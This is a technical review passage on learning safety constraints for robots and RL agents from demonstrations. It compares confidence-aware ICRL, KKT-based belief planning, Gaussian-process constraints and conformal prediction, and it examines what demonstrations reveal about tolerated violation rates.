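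Two further problems would remain even if the distribution were correct. First, the confidence level applies to each trajectory separately, but the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one only if every trajectory's score is low enough. With 20 independent trajectories at 90% each, the chance of this is about 12%. Second, the agent looks for trajectories with high reward rather than choosing at random. Suppose the learner overrates 100 of 1,000 possible manoeuvres. If the constraint is binding, forbidden manoeuvres often earn more than permitted ones, so the agent will tend to choose from those 100. It could violate the constraint in every episode even though 90% of the scores are right.

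The definition of $\phi(\tau)$ also fits the experiments poorly. It makes sense when people disagree about whether a lane change is safe, but the constraints in the simulators are fixed lines. A trajectory either crosses the line or doesn't, so the true $\phi$ is 0 or 1, while the score always lies between them. The score is therefore too low for every allowed trajectory and too high for every forbidden one, at any confidence level. Judging whether the inferred constraint is strict enough requires a threshold that separates allowed scores from forbidden ones, and the stated probability doesn't cover that threshold.

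It is also unclear which true constraint the comparison should use. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments, that learning from safe demonstrations recovers both the failure states and the states from which failure is unavoidable, such as that of a car five metres from a wall at high speed. An inferred constraint may therefore exclude more than the failure states even when the learner makes no allowance for its own uncertainty. Comparing it with the failure states alone would then overstate the learner's caution.

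Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with their method may still break the true constraint, and they leave a guarantee against this to future work. They also point out that the method assumes infallible demonstrators. In their summary, they nevertheless promise a constraint at least as strict as the true one "with the desired level of confidence", but they do not prove this weaker claim either. Methods that do prove a probability of safety usually need cases whose safety is known. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), for example, sets aside a calibration dataset for this purpose.

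### Later work

The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, which shares three authors with the confidence-aware paper, repeats the claim about the confidence level and recommends the method for deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations, but includes no new tests of the claim or the recommendation.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that uncertainty-aware methods, including the confidence-aware one, still require an agent to explore while it learns. Outside a simulator, this exploration may break the constraint the agent is trying to infer. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues had also named training from recorded data alone as a goal for future work.

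Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations alone, then use it to generate higher-reward trajectories close to the demonstrated ones. A demonstrator who maximises reward would have taken these trajectories if they were allowed, so the learner treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. It also trains the constraint network to agree with the KKT conditions. They report that in simulated robot tasks their method behaves more safely than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and that it uses no recordings of violations.

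This removes the need for risky exploration, but the learner is still uncertain. The method returns a single constraint, and the user cannot set how cautious it should be. If the demonstrator overlooked a better route, or the learned model wrongly predicts that a route would earn more, the learner will treat an allowed route as forbidden.

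## Planning under a belief about where the constraint lies

A robot can keep every constraint that the demonstrations allow, rather than commit to one as Zhang and colleagues' robot does. It gives each constraint a probability and chooses a path that is safe with, say, 90% probability. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) developed this approach for robot arms and quadrotors (drones with four rotors) in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. An earlier method of theirs accepted only paths that satisfied every possible constraint, and such a path may not exist in a cluttered room, where a few demonstrations leave many constraints possible.

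### The constraints that fit the demonstrations

Their demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as the length of the path, and the robot's movements are deterministic. The unknown constraint belongs to a known family with parameters $\theta$. For a box-shaped obstacle, $\theta$ holds the positions of its six faces. Let $g(x_t,\theta)$ be positive when the state $x_t$ is inside the obstacle, and let $J(\xi)$ be the cost of the whole path $\xi$. Singh and colleagues used the KKT conditions to narrow down a driver's attitude to risk, and here the same conditions narrow down $\theta$. Without the terms for known constraints, such as the robot's dynamics, they are

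$$g(x_t,\theta) \le 0, \qquad \mu_t \ge 0, \qquad \mu_t\, g(x_t,\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla J(\xi) + \sum_t \mu_t \nabla g(x_t,\theta) = 0 .$$

The number $\mu_t$ acts like the force with which the obstacle pushes on the path at step $t$, and it is zero unless the path touches the obstacle. The last equation requires these pushes to balance the pull towards a lower cost. A string pulled tight around a post likewise bends only where it touches the post.

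A value of $\theta$ is consistent with the demonstrations if some set of forces satisfies the conditions for all of them. The algorithm finds the largest box of consistent values in parameter space, removes that box from the search, and repeats until no consistent values are left. Chou and colleagues prove that the boxes then cover every consistent value, and that the search ends after a finite number of rounds if the obstacle is a union of boxes.

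The belief $b(\theta)$ then comes from a prior $p(\theta)$ by deleting everything inconsistent:

$$b(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal F} p(\theta')\,d\theta'} \;\text{ if } \theta \in \mathcal F, \qquad b(\theta) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of consistent values. In the experiments the prior is uniform, so all consistent values are equally likely.

Inference from the KKT conditions uses less of the evidence than the maximum-entropy model does, because the conditions require only that no *small* change would improve the path. Suppose a demonstrator walks all the way round a building that has a passage through the middle. Under the maximum-entropy model, the detour is strong evidence that the passage is closed, but under the KKT conditions it is no evidence, because shifting the route slightly would not lead through the passage. The weaker assumption keeps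 the learner from inferring a false constraint when a demonstrator overlooks a shortcut, but it leaves more possible constraints in the belief.

### Paths with a stated probability of safety

For a new task, the robot looks for the cheapest path that satisfies

$$P_{\theta \sim b}\big(\xi \text{ is safe under } \theta\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

This chance constraint concerns the learner's epistemic uncertainty, since the path itself is either safe or unsafe.

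In one of the 2020 examples, a single demonstration reveals the left, right and bottom edges of a box but not its top. Suppose the bottom edge is 2 metres above the ground and the top is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 8 metres. A drone flying over the box at height $h$ is safe with probability $(h-3)/5$, which is 80% at 7 metres and 90% at 7.5 metres. The drone is certain to clear the box only at 8 metres, and the extra height takes more energy.

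The stated probability depends on the prior. Chou and colleagues also describe a prior that weights boxes in proportion to their dimensions. With that prior, the path at 7.5 metres has an 84% chance of being safe, and the drone must climb to 7.7 metres to reach 90%. The demonstrations in this example give no information about the top edge, so the data do not favour either prior's figure.

With more parameters, the values for which a path is safe can form a complicated region, and the planner has to integrate the belief over it. The planner fills the region with boxes and adds up their volumes. The boxes may miss some safe values but never include an unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore prove that any path their planner finds has at least the required probability of safety, although another path may better meet the planner's objective. The proof covers a uniform prior and problems that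 the solver can handle exactly, which in practice means simplified dynamics. In other cases, the planner samples constraints from the belief, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Updating the belief on contact

The robot also learns while it moves. After each observation, it discards the constraints that no longer fit and plans again. Suppose the drone accepts an 80% chance of clearing the box and flies at 7 metres. If it hits the box, the top must lie between 7 and 8 metres, so a second attempt at 7.5 metres has a 50% chance of success, and a 90% chance now requires flying at 7.9 metres. If it gets across, 7 metres is safe for every later flight.

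Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of partly unknown size. They had one demonstration from which to infer seven parameters, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort. The robot had 30 time steps to reach the goal, too few to satisfy every possible constraint. The safest initial plan the algorithm found was safe for 69.1% of the belief, so it would have returned no plan to a user who required 90%.

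The algorithm also prepared four contingency plans, one for each successive violation. They were safe for 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the belief that would remain after that violation. These figures imply a 69% chance of no violation, a 17% chance of exactly one, and an average of about 0.52 violations. The average over the simulated trials was 0.54. A baseline that sampled constraints and tried to satisfy as many as possible averaged 1.30 violations, and an optimistic planner that avoided only the regions certain to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

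The researchers also compared the predicted distribution of violations with the results of 500,000 trials and found a close match. They drew the true constraint in every trial from the robot's own belief, so the match confirms that the planner calculates its probabilities correctly but doesn't show that real obstacles are typical draws from a uniform prior.

A harder test used a seven-joint arm near a storage rack. Two demonstrations revealed part of a shelf, and the arm had to move from below the shelf to above it. It could detect contact only when a joint exceeded its torque limit, so the contact could be anywhere beyond that joint. The arm hit a box on the lower shelf that the model didn't include. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the algorithm added a second box, updated the belief and found a path to the goal.

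The arm's joints turned through a total of 8.19 radians. Without the demonstrations and the assumption of box-shaped obstacles, the total was 18.24 radians, and an optimistic planner needed 143.31. This shows that even two demonstrations can greatly reduce a robot's trial and error. However, the planner used 100 constraints sampled from the belief, so the proof doesn't cover this experiment. Updating the belief was also slow, taking 30 minutes for one contact with 300 possible locations.

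In another test, a quadrotor with a two-metre sensing range crossed a maze after five demonstrations that revealed little about the size of five obstacles. It reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that accepted only guaranteed-safe paths and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that explored a dead end. The quadrotor avoided collisions by entering a doubtful region only if it could see the region in time to brake. Its safety therefore came from sensing and braking, and the belief mainly helped it choose an efficient route.

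### A boundary of unknown shape

Boxes describe obstacles such as trees poorly, and the search for consistent boxes takes exponentially longer as the number of boxes grows. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2022), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, therefore do not assume that the constraint belongs to a known family of shapes. They use the KKT conditions to find points on the constraint boundary, whatever its shape, and then fit a Gaussian process to those points.

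The learner first finds where the demonstrator touched the boundary. For each time step, it sets the unknown constraint's force to zero and checks whether the known constraints alone can balance the equation. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be exerting a force, so the state lies on the boundary, where $g = 0$. This check distinguishes a car that curves because it cannot turn more sharply from one that curves around an obstacle. It misses some contacts, such as when a car drives straight along a flat boundary, because the car would take the same path if the boundary weren't there.

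The size and direction of the missing force then give the gradient of $g$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, at each contact point. The conditions don't determine the gradient's length, but this doesn't affect the shape of the boundary. Sometimes several directions fit, for example when a car is braking at its limit. The learner runs two further checks for such cases and discards the points where the direction is ambiguous.

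The flexible model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Chou and colleagues fit it to the zeros and the gradients, with a penalty that keeps the demonstrated states on the safe side by a chosen number of standard deviations. The fitted process has low uncertainty near the contact points and high uncertainty elsewhere.

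The robot grows a tree of possible movements from its starting state. Before adding a branch, it calculates the probability that *all* the states from the start to the tip of the branch are safe, and it rejects the branch if this is below $1-\delta$. The risks add up along the path, so checking each state separately would not be enough. Errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, and the Gaussian process provides the correlations needed to calculate the joint probability.

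The table gives the percentage of states that the learned constraint wrongly marked as safe or unsafe, first using the mean of the process and then with a margin of two standard deviations. The last column is for a method that fits a fixed number of boxes.

| Task | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly safe, with margin | Wrongly unsafe, with margin | Wrongly safe, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
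| Car on hilly ground | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 65 | 5.9 |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.19 | 87 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 31 | 14.9 |
| Three-joint arm | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 71 | 17.2 |

The box method was exact on the task where the obstacles were two boxes and the researchers specified this. On the other tasks, it reached its time limit of one to six hours and missed much of the unsafe region. A neural network fitted to the same contact points wrongly marked 11% to 23% of states as safe. With only 9 to 50 demonstrations per task, the Gaussian process made much better use of the data.

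The margin makes dangerous errors rare, but it also rules out between a third and nearly nine tenths of the states that are in fact allowed, because the process is uncertain wherever there is no contact point nearby. The planner doesn't use this margin, but its joint probability has a similar effect. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their plans stay close to the demonstrations and may restrict the robot needlessly.

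With a required safety probability of 0.9, all five plans shown for the car and all six shown around the tree satisfied the true constraint. This is weak evidence that the 90% is accurate. The probability refers to which constraint is true, so plans for the same map tend to succeed or fail together. The eleven plans therefore amount to two draws of a constraint, and the researchers chose both.

### Choosing the next demonstration

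The Gaussian process is uncertain where no demonstration touched the constraint boundary, so well-placed contact points help more than extra demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* builds on the 2022 method to collect such points. The learner samples several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process and, for each one, finds the boundary point where the process is most uncertain. It then gives the demonstrator a start on one side of that point and a goal on the other, so that the shortest allowed path would touch the boundary there.

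On three simulated tasks with a wheeled vehicle, the active learner classified at least 99.5% of sampled states correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when start and goal states were chosen at random. On a quadrotor, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%, respectively. An experiment with a real seven-joint arm also favoured the active learner, but the researchers gave no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

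The newer method is presented as an improvement on earlier active methods, including *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022). It handles high-dimensional constraints in continuous spaces and doesn't need examples of violations, but it gives no guarantee about later plans. Its queries also carry some risk, because the learner requires only a 55% chance, and in one case 30%, that a start or goal state is safe. Someone who knows the real constraint therefore has to be able to refuse a query.

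### Calibrating on errors that a person has flagged

All these methods learn from what a competent demonstrator did. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead has a person watch a robot's own policy, usually in simulation, and stop it as soon as it becomes unsafe. These stops give the learner a few confirmed examples of unsafe states. The method needs no reward function, optimal behaviour or family of constraints.

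Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such examples into a bound on future errors. Suppose the person stops $N$ runs, and the states at which she stops them are $x_1,\dots,x_N$. For each, the learner measures the distance to the nearest of the others. It sorts these $N$ distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as a radius $r$, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil .$$

The suspect region contains every state within $r$ of a recorded error. Feldman and colleagues prove that the next unsafe run will end in this region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They reason that the next error is as likely to be an outlier as any recorded one.

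With 25 errors and $\varepsilon = 20\%$, the radius is the 21st smallest distance. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ with 25 errors is about 4%, and a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 recorded errors. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also subtract the distance to the nearest *safe* state, and the proof still holds.

If the robot raises an alarm whenever it enters the region, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of unsafe runs will go without an alarm. The chance that a run becomes unsafe without warning is then at most $\varepsilon\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of runs that become unsafe. In one simulation, a quadrotor that didn't know about four obstacles crashed in 52% of runs, so with $\varepsilon=20\%$ the bound on unwarned crashes was about 10%. None of the 50 test runs with the warning system ended in a collision. The rate of unwarned crashes can be lower than the bound because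 an alarm earlier in the run also counts.

The guarantee is an average over possible sets of 25 errors, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. It applies only to the policy the person watched, starting from the same distribution of states. If the robot switches to a backup controller after an alarm, the bound still covers crashes before the alarm but not what the backup controller does. Feldman and colleagues report that such a backup improved safety in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. This is evidence about that controller and does not follow from the theorem.

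### Combining confidence with a violation rate

A figure of 90% can refer to quite different events in these methods.

| Method | Event with the stated probability | What has to be random in the assumed way |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware ICRL (Beta quantiles) | the score of a trajectory is no higher than its true value | the learned Beta distribution, without a proof |
| Chou and colleagues, 2020 | this path avoids the true obstacle | the obstacle is a draw from the prior, limited to consistent values |
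| Chou and colleagues, 2022 | this path satisfies the true constraint | the constraint is a draw from the fitted Gaussian process |
| Feldman and colleagues | if the next run becomes unsafe, an alarm sounds first or at that moment | runs are independent draws from the same policy |

When each trajectory's score has its own probability, an agent that searches for high reward tends to pick trajectories that its learner has overrated. A robot that plans under a belief about where the constraint lies avoids this problem if the belief is a correct posterior, because it calculates the probability for the path it has actually chosen. If the prior is wrong, the problem returns, because the path it chooses will often run where the prior is too optimistic.

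None of these figures alone gives the chance that a deployed agent breaks the true constraint. For a learned policy, that chance depends on two things. Let $\lambda$ again be the confidence level, the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, and let $v$ be the highest rate at which the policy breaks the inferred constraint. If the inferred constraint is strict enough, every true violation is also a violation of the inferred constraint, so true violations occur in at most a fraction $v$ of episodes. If it is too loose, nothing limits the rate, and the worst case is a violation in every episode. Therefore

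$$P(\text{true violation}) \;\le\; \lambda v + (1-\lambda) .$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $v = 0.05$, the bound is $0.045 + 0.1 = 14.5\%$. A higher $\lambda$ lowers the bound. The calculation requires the 5% rate to hold for each inferred constraint that is strict enough. If the 5% is only an average over many training runs, the violations could all occur in runs with a strict enough constraint, and the bound rises to $5\% + 10\% = 15\%$.

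Most of the 14.5% comes from uncertainty about the constraint, because a policy that never broke the inferred constraint would reduce the bound only to 10%. To guarantee an overall violation probability of at most 5%, a designer needs more than 95% confidence in the constraint. The policy may break the inferred constraint in only about 1% of episodes at 96% confidence, and in 4% at 99%.

The bound is pessimistic if the inferred constraint is only slightly too loose. If the agent would then break the true constraint in 30% of episodes instead of all of them, the total is 7.5%. But calculating that figure requires knowing how the agent would behave under a wrong constraint. A reward-seeking agent often goes right up to the inferred limit, so the worst case is plausible.

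The same formula applies to a robot that follows a planned path imperfectly. Suppose the path is safe with probability 0.9, and gusts of wind push the robot off it in 5% of flights, whether or not the path is safe. The chance of a violation per flight is again at most 14.5%. If the robot flies the same path ten times, the gusts are a new risk each time, but the path is either safe on all ten flights or on none, depending on where the obstacle is.

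### When the premises fail

The guarantees for a planned path require the demonstrator to be close to optimal. If a careful operator keeps an arm 10 centimetres away from a shelf, the learner takes the bend in her path for contact and places the shelf 10 centimetres too close. This error makes the robot more cautious, but the opposite error is more serious. If the operator's path cuts 2 centimetres into the forbidden region, the condition $g(x_t,\theta)\le 0$ rules out the true obstacle, just as a single violation does in the likelihood of a hard constraint. A planner set to 99% safety then computes that probability from the wrong belief, and the mistake goes undetected because a slightly smaller box still fits the data.

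In 2020, Chou and colleagues allowed demonstrations to be only approximately optimal by turning the conditions on forces into penalties, but still required that the demonstrations never violate the constraint. They repeated the arm experiment with imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The arm behaved much as before, hitting the unmodelled box and then reaching the goal, with a total movement of 7.78 radians. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one task.

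The 2022 method is more fragile because it infers contact from any imbalance that the known constraints can't explain. A person's path is never perfectly smooth, so without a tolerance for noise the learner would treat every wobble as contact with an obstacle. The researchers avoided this problem by generating the demonstrations with a numerical solver, and they list the need for exactly locally optimal demonstrations as a limitation.

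A wrong cost function has a similar effect. If a walker curves across a lawn to stay in the shade, but the learner believes that she wants the shortest path, it will infer an obstacle on the sunny side. Chou and colleagues show how to extend the 2020 method to a cost with unknown weights, by searching for consistent pairs of weights and constraints. This works only if shade is one of the features in the cost. The extension also widens the belief, because either the cost or an obstacle could now explain some of the curves.

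The arm collided because the assumed family of constraints was wrong. Before contact, the belief gave no probability to a second box, so no setting of $\varepsilon$ could have made the arm avoid it. The algorithm detected the error only because no single box could explain the collision. A Gaussian process is less restrictive but favours smooth functions, so the sharp corners in the two-box task caused ripples in the learned constraint.

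Feldman and colleagues avoid these premises by requiring recorded failures and a fixed policy. Their guarantee therefore can't be transferred to a new task the way a learned obstacle can. A quadrotor that has learned where one controller crashes must collect new crashes, at least in simulation, before the same bound applies to another controller.

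## What demonstrations can show about the tolerated violation rate

A designer who accepts that an agent will sometimes break a limit has to decide how often is acceptable. The demonstrator's tolerance is an obvious choice, but researchers disagree about whether a learner can infer it. McPherson and colleagues estimate a tolerated risk for each step from the riskiest action in the recordings. Gaurav's method for chance constraints and Xu and Liu's method for CVaR limits instead require the designer to set a tolerated rate or a tail fraction before training.

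A learner that knows the cost function and the budget can count how many recorded episodes exceeded the budget. But the demonstrator may have been willing to exceed it more often than she did, because she has no reason to do so when it wouldn't increase her reward.

### When the observed rate equals the tolerated rate

Suppose a courier may take the toll road on up to 30% of her trips. If the toll road always saves time, she takes it on 30% of them. But if the other road is congested only on market days, which account for one trip in ten, and is better the rest of the time, she takes the toll road on 10% of trips. She would do the same if the limit were 10% or 50%, or if there were no limit.

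Let $\delta$ be the tolerated rate, and let $\delta_{\text{free}}$ be the rate at which the demonstrator would go over budget if she had no limit. Suppose that she maximises reward, that only one policy is best without a limit, and that she can choose at random between policies before each episode. Her long-run violation rate is then

$$\min(\delta,\; \delta_{\text{free}}).$$

If her rate were below both numbers, she would not yet be maximising reward, because she could follow the unlimited policy in a few more episodes, earn more and still stay within $\delta$.

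The observed violation rate is a lower bound on the tolerated rate, and the two are equal only when the limit binds. A learner that knows the reward can check whether it binds by solving the problem without the limit. If the courier would take the toll road on every trip without a limit but actually takes it on 30%, her tolerance is 30%. If she would take it on 10% of trips with or without the limit, her tolerance is at least 10%, and more recordings of the same trips will not narrow it down.

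Demonstrations also show less when the demonstrator can't choose randomly between policies. A machine operator who must run every job at the same speed can't use up her violation allowance by randomly varying the speed, so her recordings give only a lower bound on the tolerated rate, as they do under the per-step threshold rule.

### Three limits for the same ten episodes

Counting violations requires a budget. If the budget is unknown too, the learner has to infer both the budget and the tolerated violation rate, and the costs alone can't determine both. In the ten episodes used earlier to compare the four kinds of limit, three episodes used 2, 4 and 14 units of energy and the rest used none. With a budget of 3, 20% of the episodes are over budget. With a budget of 10, 10% are over, and with a budget of 14, none are. All three pairs of budget and violation rate fit the recordings.

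These limits allow different behavior, so the ambiguity is more serious than not knowing whether a cost and its budget have both been doubled, which is harmless. An agent with a budget of 14 and no tolerance may use 13 units in every episode, while an agent with a budget of 3 and a tolerance of 20% may do so in at most one episode in five.

The learner can use rewards to determine the tolerated violation rate if the demonstrator turned down an option with a higher reward. Suppose the ten episodes are ten equally common kinds of job, and the learner knows the reward for every option on each job. The table shows which limits on the violation rate are consistent with her refusing a particular option.

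| Better-paying option that she declined | Budget 3, tolerance 20% | Budget 10, tolerance 10% | Budget 14, tolerance 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units on the job where she used 2 | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| 12 units on the job where she used 4 | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit |
| 20 units on the job where she used 14 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits |

With a budget of 3 and a tolerance of 20%, she already goes over on two jobs, so she can't use 5 units on a third, though the other two limits would allow it. But under this limit she has no reason to refuse 12 units on a job where she used 4, because that job is over budget either way. (The table assumes that she couldn't gain by using more on one job and cutting another back to within the budget.) If she never declined a better-paying option, her choices are consistent with all three limits and with no limit at all.

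The learner also has to assume that the limit is a chance constraint. The ten jobs use 2 units on average, and each declined option would have raised the average, so an average budget of 2 fits every row of the table. Only jobs that are already over the limit could provide evidence against an average budget. On those jobs, a demonstrator under a chance constraint keeps using more energy as long as it brings any gain, while one under an average budget weighs each extra unit against what it could gain elsewhere. A risk-averse demonstrator with no limit would also hold back on those jobs.

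### What the identifiability theorems cover

An unknown is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the reverse of ICRL, in which the learner knows the costs and budgets and infers the reward. They show how much the argument above depends on knowing the reward.

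In their smallest example, a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. She maximises reward plus entropy, so without a limit she would pick the better action 88% of the time. A limit caps that action at 75%, so she picks it exactly that often. A learner that overlooked the cap would conclude that the better action is worth only 1.10 more than the other, while one that knows about the cap can conclude only that it is worth *at least* 1.10 more, because she would also pick it 75% of the time if its advantage were larger.

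In the same example, a learner who knows that the advantage is 2 can infer from the observed 75% that a limit exists and that it is 75%. If the limit were 90%, the demonstrator would choose the better action 88% of the time, as she would with no limit. A learner who knows neither the reward nor the limit cannot tell whether the 75% comes from a limit of 75% or from an advantage of 1.10 with no limit.

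Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. Whenever a limit binds, the learner can add any positive multiple of that limit's cost to a reward that fits the demonstrations, and the result still fits. They also prove that a learned reward is sure to give the right behaviour under all budgets and slightly different dynamics only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. One remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If no combination of those features can reproduce the cost, or the reshaping of rewards that leaves behaviour unchanged, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. The learner can check this condition in advance when it knows the dynamics. The theorems take the budget as given, so they don't show whether a learner could infer it.

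Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward known and infer the cost. One of their lemmas is the counterpart of the rule above for average-cost limits. If the demonstrator passes up an action that would earn more, her average cost must equal the budget exactly. They then describe every cost function that fits her behaviour:

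$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^c(s')\big].$$

Here $A^r(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ would bring than the demonstrator's usual behaviour, $V^c(s)$ is her expected future cost from state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The learner can compute $A^r$, but $\zeta$ can be any non-negative function that is positive wherever $A^r$ is positive. The demonstrations therefore show which untried actions must have a higher cost than hers, but not how much higher. A violation rate depends on those amounts, because they determine whether an episode goes over budget.

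This theory also takes the budget as given, and for budgets above zero it assumes that the demonstrator never randomises. It excludes the courier who takes the toll road on 30% of trips, because it requires all the actions she takes in a given state to have the same expected cost, and her two roads cost 10 and nothing. Yue and colleagues note that a random policy would require more information, such as whether she has used up the budget and what her other actions earn. The restriction matters because it leaves out the kind of mixture that reveals a tolerated rate. Some randomising is usually optimal under a limit on an average, since a single fixed route rarely uses up the budget exactly.

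### How many episodes it takes

Even when the limit binds and the learner is given the budget, it has only a sample of episodes. If $n$ independent episodes contain no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$.

| Recordings | Long-run violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 violations in 40 episodes | up to 7.2% |
| 0 in 100 | up to 3.0% |
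| 0 in 299 | up to 1.0% |
| 0 in 2,995 | up to 0.1% |
| 5 in 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean episodes, but ICRL experiments often use between 40 and 150. A hundred episodes with five violations can't distinguish a demonstrator who tolerates 2% from one who tolerates 11%. If the episodes aren't independent, for example because one tired driver recorded twenty of them in a night, the range of plausible rates should be wider still.

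Sampling error can also mislead a learner that already has the right rate. Suppose the courier's true rate is 30% and the designer enters 30% into Gaurav's method. In 43% of datasets of 50 trips, the courier will take the toll road on more than 30% of them. The entered rate is then lower than the observed one, and a learner that solves the constraint step exactly drops the limit, as it would for any rate set too low. Entering the observed rate avoids this failure, but the agent's behaviour will then reflect the sampling error.

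### Violations that nobody chose

Measurement noise can make a demonstrator who tolerates no violations appear to break a limit. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) considers demonstrations that are optimal but recorded with random errors. If a driver holds her speed exactly at the limit, about half of the readings will be above it. With ten independent readings, the chance that at least one is above the limit is 99.9%.

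Noise can also hide a limit. The usual KKT method treats a limit as influencing the demonstrator only when her state lies exactly on it. Noisy readings almost never lie exactly on a limit, so the method treats every limit as irrelevant and misjudges her objective. Rickenbach and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it and estimate the penalty's weight together with the objective. They prove that this gives the same result when the data are perfect, and it outperformed the usual relaxations on three simulated systems with noisy data. Their method assumes that the limit is known. If it is unknown, a higher limit could also explain the high readings, so the learner needs to know how large the sensor's errors are. For example, if the speedometer is accurate to within one kilometre per hour, noise alone cannot explain a reading eight over the limit.

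Clumsy execution can also cause violations. Zhang and colleagues tested their learned constraints in four simulated mazes, with a planner that chose a route and a simple controller that followed it. They also gave the same planner the true obstacles. It planned only through permitted cells, but the controller cut corners, and the robot was inside an obstacle in 1.8%, 3.2% and 6.0% of steps in three of the mazes and in none in the fourth, which had a round obstacle. Treating these rates as tolerances would give four different values for one planner that allows no violations. The controller's error also inflates the violation rates for learned constraints. In the maze with the 6.0% rate, the robot using the learned constraint broke the true one in 9.3% of steps, so about two thirds of that rate would remain even with perfect knowledge of the constraint.

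Their method also requires a tolerance of zero, because it treats any higher-reward route that the demonstrator passed up as forbidden. For the courier, this would imply that the toll road is forbidden on the 70% of trips when she avoids it, even though the other 30% show that it is allowed.

Liu and colleagues tested how well learners cope with violations by adding random actions to their simulated experts' behaviour until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded episodes contained a violation. On the HalfCheetah robot, the learned agents broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward as the share of episodes with violations rose. The hard-constraint method of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, though it too did much worse at 80%. These experiments test robustness to mistakes, since random actions break the constraint whether or not doing so increases the reward.

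Reward can help distinguish deliberate violations from accidents, because deliberate violations concentrate where they gain the most. Suppose 20 of the courier's 100 trips carry urgent parcels, for which the toll road is worth much more than usual. If she chooses her 30 toll trips deliberately, she takes the toll road on all 20 urgent trips and on 10 of the other 80. If she takes it by misreading signs, and does so equally often on every kind of trip, only about 6 of the 30 will be urgent. If she hurries with urgent parcels and so misreads signs more often on those trips, the number will fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell from the pattern alone whether her violations were deliberate.

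A demonstrator's limited skill can also make a limit seem to bind when it doesn't. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* uses 40 recordings per task of people steering simulated robots by keyboard. Its method, SafeQIL, doesn't try to recover a constraint. The table compares the people, an agent that ignored safety, and the SafeQIL agent. Cost measures contact with hazards, averaged over episodes.

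| Task | Reward, people | Reward, unconstrained agent | Cost, people | Cost, unconstrained agent | Cost, SafeQIL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 | 27.5 | 0 | 49 | 34 |
| Circle near a boundary | 24.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 392 | 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 | 19.5 | 0 | 299 | 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 245 | 57 |

On three tasks the people earned less than the unconstrained agent, perhaps because a limit on violations was binding or because a person at a keyboard is slower than a trained agent. On the pushing task the people earned five times as much as the agent, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show what an unconstrained expert would do, and a learner that estimated $\delta_{\text{free}}$ from it would be wrong. The people's demonstrations contain no violations, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to 7%. If the people had repeated any run that went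 badly, we could infer nothing about the rate from these demonstrations.

### Several demonstrators in one dataset

Demonstrations often come from many people, whose tolerances may differ. Suppose ten couriers make 20 trips each, and 20 of the 200 trips use the toll road. Every courier may use it on 10% of trips, or one may use it every time and the others never. If the dataset doesn't record who made each trip, the two cases look identical, and a learner can estimate only the average of the couriers' rates.

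Even two trips by the same courier help distinguish a shared violation rate from a mix of couriers with different rates. If every courier uses the toll road on 10% of trips, both trips will use it 1% of the time, compared with 10% if one courier in ten always uses it and the rest never do. Names, or anything else that links a courier's trips, are therefore more useful than extra anonymous recordings. The distinction matters to a designer because an agent with a 10% rate would behave like none of the couriers in the second case.

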